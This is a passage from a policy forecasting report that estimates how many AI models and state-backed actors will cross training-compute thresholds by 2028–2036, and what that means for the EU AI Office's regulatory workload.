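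Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assign 30 to 40% of it to training and spread that share over models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. They then divide the compute in each size band by the compute of a typical model in that band to get the number of models.

Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year, and a tenth of that normally goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If a typical model in that band takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, there will be about three of them. The full calculation covers every band and is repeated with many different growth rates and distributions to produce a range of results. The table gives the total number of models to date.

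| Threshold | End of 2026, median | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |

Subtracting one row from the other gives roughly 53 models between the two thresholds at the end of 2026 and 84 at the end of 2028. Any state-backed models that cross 10^25 in this period will probably fall between the two thresholds. Most of the growth that Kumar and Manning forecast is above the higher threshold, among models that few governments could train by 2028.

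The paper forecasts that a threshold that stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Two of their inputs now look too high. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, rather than the 4.1-fold they assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold would leave the total 2.4 times smaller.

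The training share is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models. If research takes half of a company's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, final runs take about 5% of the total. This evidence comes from one company, but 5% is far below the forecast's 30 or 40%. Both problems would make the forecast too high, unless Kumar and Manning also started from too low a total.

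### Building down from the largest run

Epoch AI first estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the hardware by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then uses the distribution of training compute from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how far other models fall below the largest, and adjusts the distribution to allow for more or fewer models near the top. Finally, it draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to release that year and counts those above each threshold.

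Three of the six inputs are the same in every scenario. Speed per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, the longest training run starts at 100 days and lengthens by about 13% a year, and the historical distribution keeps its general shape.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
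| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

"Notable" models meet at least one of Epoch AI's criteria, such as state-of-the-art results, heavy use or many citations. A model and all the versions its developer makes from it count as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which was built on V3, are one model.

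In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction in 2025 and then stop increasing their spending. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and it needs about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone. Epoch AI considers that unlikely. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts.

Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a continuation of the 4.6-fold yearly growth in the largest run, but its published inputs imply growth of only about 3.4-fold a year. Going from a $3 billion cluster at the start of 2025 to a $200 billion one in 2030 means spending grows about 2.3-fold a year, and improvements in hardware and run duration account for the rest. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI made a late correction to the 2030 figure, cutting it from $300 billion because the total power demand looked too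 high.

The discrepancy has little effect on the forecast for 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's own sensitivity analysis. Epoch AI varied one input at a time and measured the change in the number of models above the threshold. In the early years, the number of models near the largest run matters most. By 2030 it hardly matters, because the largest runs are so far above the threshold that a model can be much smaller and still cross it. The total number of models matters more over time, and the shape of the distribution matters throughout. Using the 2017 distribution instead of the 2010 one can change the count by a factor of two. Spending on the largest run matters less than these two inputs, and hardware efficiency and training time matter very little.

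Once a fixed threshold is well below the frontier, the number of models above it depends mainly on how many developers, including governments, choose to train models of moderate size. That is much harder to extrapolate than the size of the largest cluster.

### How much the agreement is worth

The two median forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, at 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, but they diverge later. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 models at the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives roughly 140 models at the end of 2028, which is near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

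The two forecasts' agreement on 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models and assume that compute will be spread over models much as it was in the past. If the database misses a certain kind of model, or if developers start putting more of their compute into a few large runs, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four high levels of compute and missed by an average of five models, or 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019. The database now has 12 models from 2024 at or above 10^25 FLOP, so an error of five is substantial. The test replaced most of the inputs with a simple extrapolation of the trend in training compute, so it barely tests the spending assumptions.

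### The largest training run since 2020

Both forecasts build on Epoch AI's 2024 finding that training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year among notable models since 2010, and about 5-fold a year among leading language models since 2020. Epoch AI recommended a range of 4- to 5-fold a year and checked it by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's, and the last two extend the same calculation.

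| Date | Trend at 4-fold a year | Trend at 5-fold a year | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 |
| July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 |

The trend held for five years, but Epoch AI's summary of its findings, in a version from September 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the trend has continued, somebody has trained a model with at least five times as much compute and not disclosed it.

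Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two good reasons why growth might have paused in 2025. Companies had run out of chips and needed time to build larger data centers, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models than enlarging the pre-training run. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Epoch AI's table of notable models has no estimate for it.

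Chips are less of an obstacle than they were. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilization, it could do 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is within the range in the last row, though the company has not necessarily used it that way.

Training runs are likely to stop getting longer soon. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, by around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without the contribution from longer runs, 4.6-fold growth would fall to about 2.8-fold, unless developers compensated with more chips. A slowdown would make a frontier-relative threshold easier for governments to reach but would hardly affect the number of models above 10^25.

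### Known models in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Epoch AI's table of notable models listed 23 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). Taken at face value, these counts mean both forecasts were far too high. Their medians for the end of the month are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 to 30 above 10^26.

The table can't support that conclusion because its newest entry is from September 2025, so more than a year of releases is missing from the test. The table leaves out every model without an estimate of training compute, and leading developers now publish very little that could be used to make one. Stanford HAI finds that they increasingly withhold parameter counts and training data sizes, and that the most capable models are the least transparent.

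Epoch AI's wider list from mid-2025 helps a little, because it includes models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were probably above 10^25 even though nobody could estimate their compute. Adding Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which came out later, brings the list from 33 models to 35. If all 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out had also crossed 10^25, the total would have been 57 by September 2025. These figures make a total of 77 by the end of 2026 quite believable.

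The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to judge. The list and the table together include four models above this threshold, the fourth being Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI had forecast about ten by the start of 2026. The five leading developers certainly have enough chips for many more runs of this size. If each has trained two to five separate models above 10^26, there are now 10 to 25. This is a guess, but it suggests that Kumar and Manning's 24 is possible and Epoch AI's 30 is somewhat too high. The number may be lower still because several releases may share one large pre-training run, and these would count only once.

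The count near the frontier also looks lower than forecast. The table lists four models from the first nine months of 2025 that are within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, compared with 14 to 16 forecast for a full year. The wider list adds two Claude models with speculative compute estimates and five models with no estimate. If all seven qualified, the total would be 11.

Stanford HAI reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, another sign in favor of the lower forecasts, since Epoch AI's median scenario assumes growth of 18% a year. Epoch AI had already noticed a decline in its own data and attributed most of it to reporting delays, because a small model may need years to collect enough citations to count as notable. Such delays may still be the main cause.

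Revised estimates can move a model across a threshold. GPT-4.5 was listed at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and is at 2.1 × 10^26 in the current table, so a third of the known models above 10^26 are there because of a revision. Epoch AI considers its "likely" estimates accurate within a factor of 10 in either direction and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 10^26 could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that includes both the EU and American thresholds.

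### From models to developers

Neither forecast covers how many developers will train these models. Epoch AI lists that question as a priority for future work because the answer would show how competitive AI development is likely to become. The current table allows a rough estimate. The counts below are cumulative and cover models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

| By the end of | Models | Developers | Models per developer |
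|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 16 | 11 | 1.5 |
| September 2025 | 23 | 13 | 1.8 |

Eight developers crossed the threshold for the first time in 2024, but only two, Huawei and Alibaba, did so in the first nine months of 2025. The number of models per developer rises because developers that have crossed once tend to do so again. The true ratio is probably higher than the table suggests, since the models without estimates come mostly from companies already on the list. The combined total of 35 models gives a ratio of 2.7.

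The average also differs widely between countries. Seven American developers account for 16 of the 23 models, or about 2.3 each. The six others, in China, France and Saudi Arabia, account for seven, and only Mistral has more than one. For the kind of developer that most resembles a national program, the number of models is almost the same as the number of developers.

Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models for the end of 2028 could therefore mean anything from the present 13 developers, with about 13 models each, to about 90 developers, with 1.8 each. Neither extreme is likely. In 2025 the count rose by seven models and two developers, or 3.5 models for each new developer. A ratio of three to four models per developer in 2028 would mean roughly 40 to 55 developers, most of them private companies.

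Multiplying this by the state-backed share would be unreliable because that share depends on a single model, Aramco's Metabrain. Epoch AI's table now lists Metabrain at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly lower than before.

The database can also easily miss national models. The table includes Metabrain and Falcon 180B, but not Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA-40B or Japan's LLM-jp-3. All three used less than 10^25 FLOP, so their absence doesn't affect the present count. Similar omissions could affect later counts, because coverage gets worse further below the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. By 2030, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be at least as far below the frontier as a 10^23 model was in 2025, and the forecasts could miss three out of four such models. Most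 state-backed models that cross the EU's threshold will probably be that far below the frontier.

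## How many state-backed actors could cross by 2036

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many state-backed actors will cross each threshold. The numbers below are this report's estimates, made actor by actor. Most of the inputs are judgments that readers can replace with their own.

For each actor, the estimate multiplies three probabilities:

chance of crossing = chance of having the chips × chance of committing them × chance that the run succeeds

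An actor has the chips if it owns or has contracted enough of them to finish a training run of the given size in about 100 days at 40% utilization. It commits them if it uses them for a single training run instead of giving them to researchers, renting them out or running finished models. Adding up every actor's probability of having the chips gives the expected number that could cross. Multiplying each probability by the chance that the actor then commits them, and adding up the results, gives the expected number that will cross.

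The chance of success is the same for every actor, because they would mostly buy the same chips and copy the same published methods. It is 90% at 10^25 FLOP, 85% at 10^26, 75% at 10^27 and 70% for a run close in size to the largest. These figures are high because trouble during a run usually delays the model rather than ending the project. SK Telecom finished A.X K1 despite its slow start, though DeepSeek gave up on training R2 with Huawei chips.

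One of the four lines is relative, set at a tenth of the compute in the largest run so far. The Colossus 2 data center will hold a little under 3% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, expects to have nearly 1.44 million chips of all types in operation. The estimate assumes that the largest run uses 2% of the world's chips for 100 days. On the middle path for chip production, that is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, 7 × 10^28 in 2031 and 3 × 10^29 in 2036. For one run at a tenth of that compute, a government would need 0.2% of the world's chips, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, 2.2 million in 2031 and 10 million in 2036.

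### The UAE, Europe and South Korea

G42 has about a 95% chance of having enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run by the end of 2031, because the planned sale of GB300s would be enough on its own. Other Emirati companies are also buying chips. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* describes a purchase of chips that could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if they are as fast as B200s, although Aleria's expansion includes a data center in the United States.

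The main physical threat is Iran. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed the site beside an air base used by American aircraft. The protections under discussion include putting the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Nobody outside the project seems to know how these protections would affect its cost or schedule. A 10^26 run needs only about 40 megawatts, so it would fit in one site even if the campus were split into smaller ones. Dispersal and electricity supply would be bigger problems for a run near the frontier. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full 5-gigawatt campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the country's present demand.

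The chance that G42 commits the chips is about 60%. Emirati developers have trained several models from scratch, and going from K2-V2's 5 × 10^24 FLOP to 10^26 by 2031 would take growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. On the other hand, G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export business, as EconoTimes reported in October, and chips that are busy training can't serve paying customers. The result is

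0.95 × 0.60 × 0.85 ≈ 0.48.

The European actor is a joint project that would train on a gigafactory. If each of the seven planned sites had an independent 50% chance of running by the end of 2031, at least one would almost certainly be running by then. But the sites share a tender, a budget and a chip supplier, so 90% is a safer estimate, including the chance that an existing public machine is expanded enough. Europe is starting from a low base. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana.

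Commitment is the least likely step for Europe, at about 40%. No single body can reserve a gigafactory for one model, private tenants will want most of the chips, and several member states are already paying for their own models. A site that opens at the end of 2030 would also leave only a year for the run. The chance that a European actor crosses 10^26 by the end of 2031 is therefore 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.85, or about 31%.

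South Korea has the plan best suited to crossing 10^26 FLOP. Its government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier model from 2027, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). About 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest to training data. If a Rubin chip is four times as fast as an H100, the 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 74 days at 40% utilization, or in 140 days at the 21% that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take two years even at 40%.

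The budget works out to about $290,000 per chip, six to twelve times the price of an H100, so it presumably also covers buildings, electricity and several years of operation. Participating companies must match the public money, and their contribution could pay for more chips. The government would take shares in the venture, possibly through a new company, so the project would count as state-backed even under the strict definition.

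The chance that South Korea has the chips by 2031 is about 85%, and the chance that it commits them is 65%, the highest of the three. The developers told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. But the policy has been unsteady. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported on 30 September that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the last round of its existing competition and had not decided on a new company. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the overlap is still unresolved. The two finalists may also choose industry-specific models over the frontier project, which could leave it short of experienced engineers. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 47%.

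South Korea could cross 10^25 sooner and by another route. The original plan gives each of the two finalists 1,000 chips throughout 2027. If these are B200s running at 23% utilization, each finalist could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP that year.

### The other 73 actors

The remaining candidates fall into four tiers. The first has eight established programs: those of Saudi Arabia, Japan, India, Britain, France, Switzerland, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and the US Energy Department's laboratories. The second has six Chinese developers that are state-owned or may depend on public support, including Zhipu, China Telecom and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The third has sixteen countries, such as Canada, Taiwan and Spain, that each have or plan one substantial public machine. The fourth has one actor for each of the other 43 countries in the CNAS index.

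The table gives the inputs for the end of 2031. In each cell, the first figure is the chance of having the chips and the second is the chance of committing them.

| Actor or tier | Actors | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, G42 | 1 | 100%, 85% | 95%, 60% | 75%, 30% | 25%, 15% |
| Joint European project | 1 | 100%, 70% | 90%, 40% | 35%, 15% | 5%, 10% |
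| South Korea, frontier project | 1 | 100%, 85% | 85%, 65% | 35%, 30% | 5%, 30% |
| Established programs | 8 | 95%, 50% | 75%, 20% | 35%, 8% | 8%, 10% |
| Chinese state-backed developers | 6 | 95%, 65% | 75%, 40% | 35%, 20% | 10%, 15% |
| Countries with one large machine | 16 | 80%, 15% | 35%, 5% | 5%, 2% | 0 |
| Countries with small programs | 43 | 20%, 5% | 3%, 2% | 0 | 0 |

The figures for each tier are averages across members that differ. Saudi Arabia has probably crossed 10^25 already with Aramco's Metabrain, while the American laboratories have the chips but are instructed to adapt models that others trained. The Chinese tier gets a fairly high chance of commitment because its members already train large models from scratch and the state can direct chips to them.

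The inputs for 2028 and 2036 follow the same pattern. For the 43 small programs, the chance of having enough chips for a 10^25 training run rises from 5% in 2028 to 55% in 2036, when those chips should cost about $5–10 million, down from $70–140 million today. The chance of committing the chips to a run rises much less, from 2% to 10%, because a free model will usually do the job better.

### The forecast

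The low and high cases change the inputs for all actors at once. The low case divides the odds of having chips and the odds of committing them by three, and the high case multiplies both by three. A 75% chance, or odds of three to one, becomes 50% in the low case and 90% in the high case. All figures are cumulative and use the strict definition of state backing, except in the last column.

| End of | Threshold | Could cross (low / middle / high) | Expected to cross (low / middle / high) | Loose definition, middle (could / expected) |
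|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10^25 | 17 / 24 / 33 | 2 / 6 / 11 | 34 / 14 |
| 2028 | 10^26 | 5 / 9 / 15 | 0.3 / 1.2 / 3.8 | 17 / 5 |
| 2028 | 10^27 | 0.7 / 1.8 / 4.3 | under 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.6 | 5 / 1 |
| 2028 | A tenth of the largest run | 0.3 / 0.8 / 2.1 | under 0.1 / under 0.1 / 0.2 | 2 / 0.3 |
| 2031 | 10^25 | 28 / 38 / 50 | 5 / 11 / 19 | 48 / 20 |
| 2031 | 10^26 | 12 / 20 / 29 | 1.3 / 4.1 / 8.9 | 29 / 10 |
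| 2031 | 10^27 | 3 / 7 / 13 | 0.1 / 0.8 / 2.9 | 13 / 3.5 |
| 2031 | A tenth of the largest run | 0.6 / 1.6 / 3.9 | under 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.9 | 4 / 0.8 |
| 2036 | 10^25 | 43 / 56 / 67 | 11 / 19 / 30 | 66 / 29 |
| 2036 | 10^26 | 25 / 35 / 46 | 4 / 9 / 16 | 45 / 17 |
| 2036 | 10^27 | 11 / 18 / 27 | 1.0 / 3.3 / 7.4 | 27 / 8 |
| 2036 | A tenth of the largest run | 0.8 / 2.1 / 4.9 | under 0.1 / 0.3 / 1.5 | 5 / 1.3 |

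In the middle case, 56 state-backed actors could cross the EU's present threshold by the end of 2036, but only about 19 would have done so. For the American threshold of 10^26, the figures are 35 and 9. The expected number of state-backed actors that come within a factor of ten of the largest run is 0.3, so the chance that even one does is at most about 30%.

The loose definition adds ten companies, including Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba, Mistral, SK Telecom and LG. Several have already crossed 10^25, and they have stronger commercial reasons than any ministry to keep training larger models. The ten companies make up more than half of the expected total at every threshold in 2028. By 2036 they make up about a third of the total at 10^25 and most at 10^27.

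### Which inputs matter most

In the middle estimate, 4.1 actors are expected to cross 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2031. The next table changes one input at a time to show how each affects that number.

| Input | Change | Expected to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of state backing | Loose instead of strict | 10 |
| Chance of committing the chips | Odds divided or multiplied by three | 1.9 to 7.2 |
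| Chance of having the chips | Odds divided or multiplied by three | 2.9 to 4.9 |
| Chance that the run succeeds | 65% or 95% instead of 85% | 3.1 to 4.5 |

The count depends most on the definition, then on commitment. Better access to chips has a modest effect because the actors most likely to train a large model are also the most likely to have the hardware. The inputs for commitment have the least evidence behind them, since only one or two state-backed actors have ever crossed 10^25 and none is known to have crossed 10^26.

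Hardware matters much more near the frontier. Even if every government with enough chips committed them and every run succeeded, only one or two state-backed actors would come within a factor of ten of the largest run by 2031.

### Why the outcomes move together

If the actors' outcomes were independent, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and there would be an 80% chance that between about 8 and 14 actors had crossed the 10^25 threshold by 2031. The low and high cases give a wider range, from 5 to 19, and the actual number could fall outside even that range because each case is an average.

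American chip licensing is the clearest example of a factor that could affect many actors at once. If much stricter licensing cut the chance of having chips to a third of its middle value for every actor outside the United States and China, the number that could cross 10^26 by 2031 would fall from 20 to 10, and the number expected to cross would fall from 4.1 to 2.5. Chinese developers would then make up about 60% of the expected total. A war over Taiwan or a long shortage of memory chips would have a similar effect, but would hurt China too.

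Dependence on foreign suppliers may be weakening slightly. According to CNAS, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in its August update, and about half of the projects added since January have none. But a project with no foreign partner can still buy foreign chips, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

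Events that affect many governments at once can also raise the count. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future open models, for example after someone used one against Chinese interests. That would give dozens of governments that had relied on free models a new reason to train their own. Stricter licensing could also add a few runs by governments that already have chips and want to depend less on the United States.

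### Nuclear weapons, supercomputers and navigation satellites

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four at the time, so his range implied 11 to 21 new ones. There are nine today. The five additions are about a quarter to a half of the number he implied, and they took more than 40 years. A sixth state, South Africa, built weapons and then gave them up.

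The comparison is apt in that many more states could build nuclear weapons than chose to. Japan, Germany and Sweden all had the industry for it. In the table, the number expected to cross 10^25 is 29% of the number that could in 2031 and 34% in 2036, so the ratios are similar. In other respects the comparison is poor. A treaty, alliance guarantees and the threat of sanctions or attack all discouraged states from building nuclear weapons, and nothing similar discourages a ministry from training a language model. A training run of a fixed size also gets cheaper every year. On the other hand, states can download language models for free, which gives them less reason to train their own, and there was no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

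Supercomputers are a closer match, because governments buy them for much the same reasons and from some of the same suppliers. The first machine to perform 10^15 operations per second, a petaflop, entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 2008, in the United States. Eleven years later, in June 2019, all 500 machines on the list had passed that speed, and they were in more than two dozen countries. By 2036, thirteen years will have passed since GPT-4 became the first model known to cross the EU's threshold, so an estimate of 56 actors with enough hardware is not extravagant.

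The country at the top of the list has changed much less. Only the United States, Japan and China had the fastest machine between 1993 and 2025. Computing power is still spread more evenly near the top of the list than in the AI forecast. In late 2025, about seven countries had a machine at least a tenth as fast as the leader. The spread differs mainly because governments paid for most of those machines, while the largest AI clusters belong to companies that spend far more. The list also leaves out many private and Chinese machines, because owners decide whether to submit them. It records hardware, so it can only be used to check the "could cross" column.

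Satellite navigation is the best comparison for the frontier. Russia, China and Europe each built a global system, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. Half a century after the first GPS satellite, there are four global systems, including GPS. The forecast is for fewer than four state-backed actors near the AI frontier, because a navigation system stays useful for decades, while a model falls behind within a year or two.

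### Other forecasts

The closest prediction market asked about countries' largest models, not how many countries would cross a threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) set a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and a deadline of 1 June 2027. In December 2025, forecasters gave an American entity an 81% chance of meeting it and a non-American one 55%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The 55% figure covers private companies and any kind of model, so most forecasters were probably thinking of Chinese developers.

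That 55% forecast is much more optimistic than the table, where about one actor crosses 10^27 by the end of 2028 even under the loose definition. It now looks too high, since no Chinese model has a published estimate above 10^26. The question was supposed to resolve based on developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates, and both have become scarce. RAND has since closed the program, so the crowd can't update its forecast.

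Metaculus, another forecasting site, asked what the gap in training compute would be between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries at the start of 2030. The median of 23 forecasts in Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) was 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A later reading, shown beside Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), was 2.6 × 10^25. Grok 4 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP more than the largest Chinese model with a published estimate, so the median would be right only if Chinese developers nearly caught up in total compute. The "factor of ten" rows would then be too low under the loose definition, and possibly under the strict one. But the forecast is weak evidence for raising them, because it comes from about two dozen people, most of whom may have answered before Grok 4 came out.

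The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that 35% of countries will be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5%. That would be nearly 70 countries, about as many as CNAS lists with a national AI project. But a country can depend on a regional platform without training any models, so the forecast is better evidence of demand for alternatives to American models than of the number of actors above a threshold.

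Forecasts of model numbers offer a looser check. The median forecast by Kumar and Manning suggests roughly 40 to 55 developers above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The six actors in the table that meet the strict definition would be 11–15% of these, and the 14 that meet the loose one would be 25–35%. In mid-2025, one or two of the twelve developers (8–17%) met the strict definition and five (42%) met the loose one. The estimate therefore implies that the number of state-backed developers will grow about as fast as the number of private ones, or slightly more slowly. Near the frontier, only Epoch AI's aggressive scenario has enough models for many of them to be state-backed.

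*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models national competition without forecasting any numbers. In its diagram of causes and effects, a country's AI capability depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. As capability grows, one of these inputs runs short, and the country has to invest to relieve the shortage. Since each input takes a different time to expand, a country with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of power. Foreign suppliers postpone the limit but don't remove it, so capability follows an S-shaped curve. Rivals can also damage each other's inputs, as Iran did when it attacked data centers in the Gulf.

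Clancy and Naugle's model gives no count to compare with the table, but it accounts for how governments respond to each other, which the table does only in its low and high cases. In their diagram, a rival's progress makes a country invest more, which can start an arms race. If that happened between, say, Saudi Arabia and the UAE or Japan and South Korea, the rivals would increase their commitment together and the high case would become more likely. However, their S-shaped curve suggests lower 2036 figures, because countries that grow quickly on imported chips may run short of power or engineers before they reach 10^27. They plan to turn the diagram into a simulation, which could test which effect is stronger.

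### What to watch until the end of 2028

| Observation | Would raise the forecast | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Known state-backed models above 10^25 by the end of 2027 (middle case: about four actors, including Saudi Arabia and Zhipu) | Six or more actors | No new actor |
| South Korea's frontier project, due to start in March 2027 | One team gets all 10,000 chips | The chips go to several teams, or private investors don't match the public money |
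| European gigafactory contracts | A contract reserves months of time for one public model | No signed contract by mid-2028 |
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | G42 trains its own large model there | American customers take nearly all the chips |
| US chip export rule, open for comment until 19 January 2027 | Licenses become routine for government buyers | The license requirement spreads to more countries |
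| Free models | Leading Chinese developers stop releasing their weights | New open models stay within a few months of the frontier |
| Chinese private developers | They move large runs to state-owned data centers | They keep access to enough private or foreign chips |

The first observation is the most informative because it tests commitment. If no new actor crosses 10^25 by the end of 2027, even though more than a dozen have the chips to do so, the commitment odds should fall by at least half. That would lower the 2031 estimate for 10^25 from 11 actors to about 8. If even one government outside the United States and China crossed 10^26, that would be stronger evidence in the other direction, since the middle case gives each such actor at most a one-in-four chance of doing so by the end of 2028.

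A job advertisement for engineers who have trained models on thousands of chips, or a budget line for one long training run, would be better evidence that a government intends to cross a threshold than news of chip purchases. If a country already has 10,000 chips, another 20,000 does little to change whether it can cross 10^25 FLOP, and the buyer may have rented them out before they arrive.

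## Whether oversight based on thresholds can still work

If about 11 state-backed actors pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2031, as in the middle forecast, regulators will have more documents to read, tests to run and incidents to follow up. They may also have less reach, because a government that trains its own model may not have to give a regulator any documents. More money and staff would largely solve the workload problem but would do little to extend regulators' reach to such governments.

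### The workload at the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has grown quickly. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff half a year before the rules for the most advanced models took effect. Only about 30 of them worked on the AI Act, and he wanted more than 200. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the office later had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the staff who evaluate models.

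About half of the 140 staff work in the two units that matter here, one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. The European Commission also lists units for robotics, health, innovation and "societal good". The two relevant units have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them.

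*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that the office is meant to use in sequence. The office first asks a provider for documents. If these are insufficient, or if the expert panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. It can then require changes or take the model off the market. Full evaluations are therefore meant to be rare, which keeps the office's workload down.

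So far the AI Office has mostly asked for documents. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links to a report that more than 30 providers received the requests. The two units together have about two people for each of those providers.

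Nobody has published how many hours it takes to oversee a covered model, so the table below uses assumed figures of a quarter of one person's year for routine supervision of a model and two person-years for a full evaluation (for example, eight people for three months). The numbers of models are Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 10^25 FLOP, with half of the models assumed to have gone out of service.

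| Work in 2028, in person-years | Median forecast (165 models) | Upper forecast (306 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision of models in service | 21 | 38 |
| Full evaluation of ten models | 20 | 20 |
| Full evaluation of every new model instead | 88 | 229 |

If the office evaluates ten models a year, it needs 41 to 58 people, which the two units could spare. If it evaluates every new model, it needs 109 people in the median case and 267 in the upper one. The two units should have 111 people by the end of 2027, so the median case would take nearly all of them. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. That would more than cover the median case, but not the upper one.

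State-backed developers add little to this workload. In the middle forecast, 19 of them will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by 2036. If each had three models in service and the office fully evaluated one of each developer's models every year, the work would take about 52 people. The office will have no authority over most of these models.

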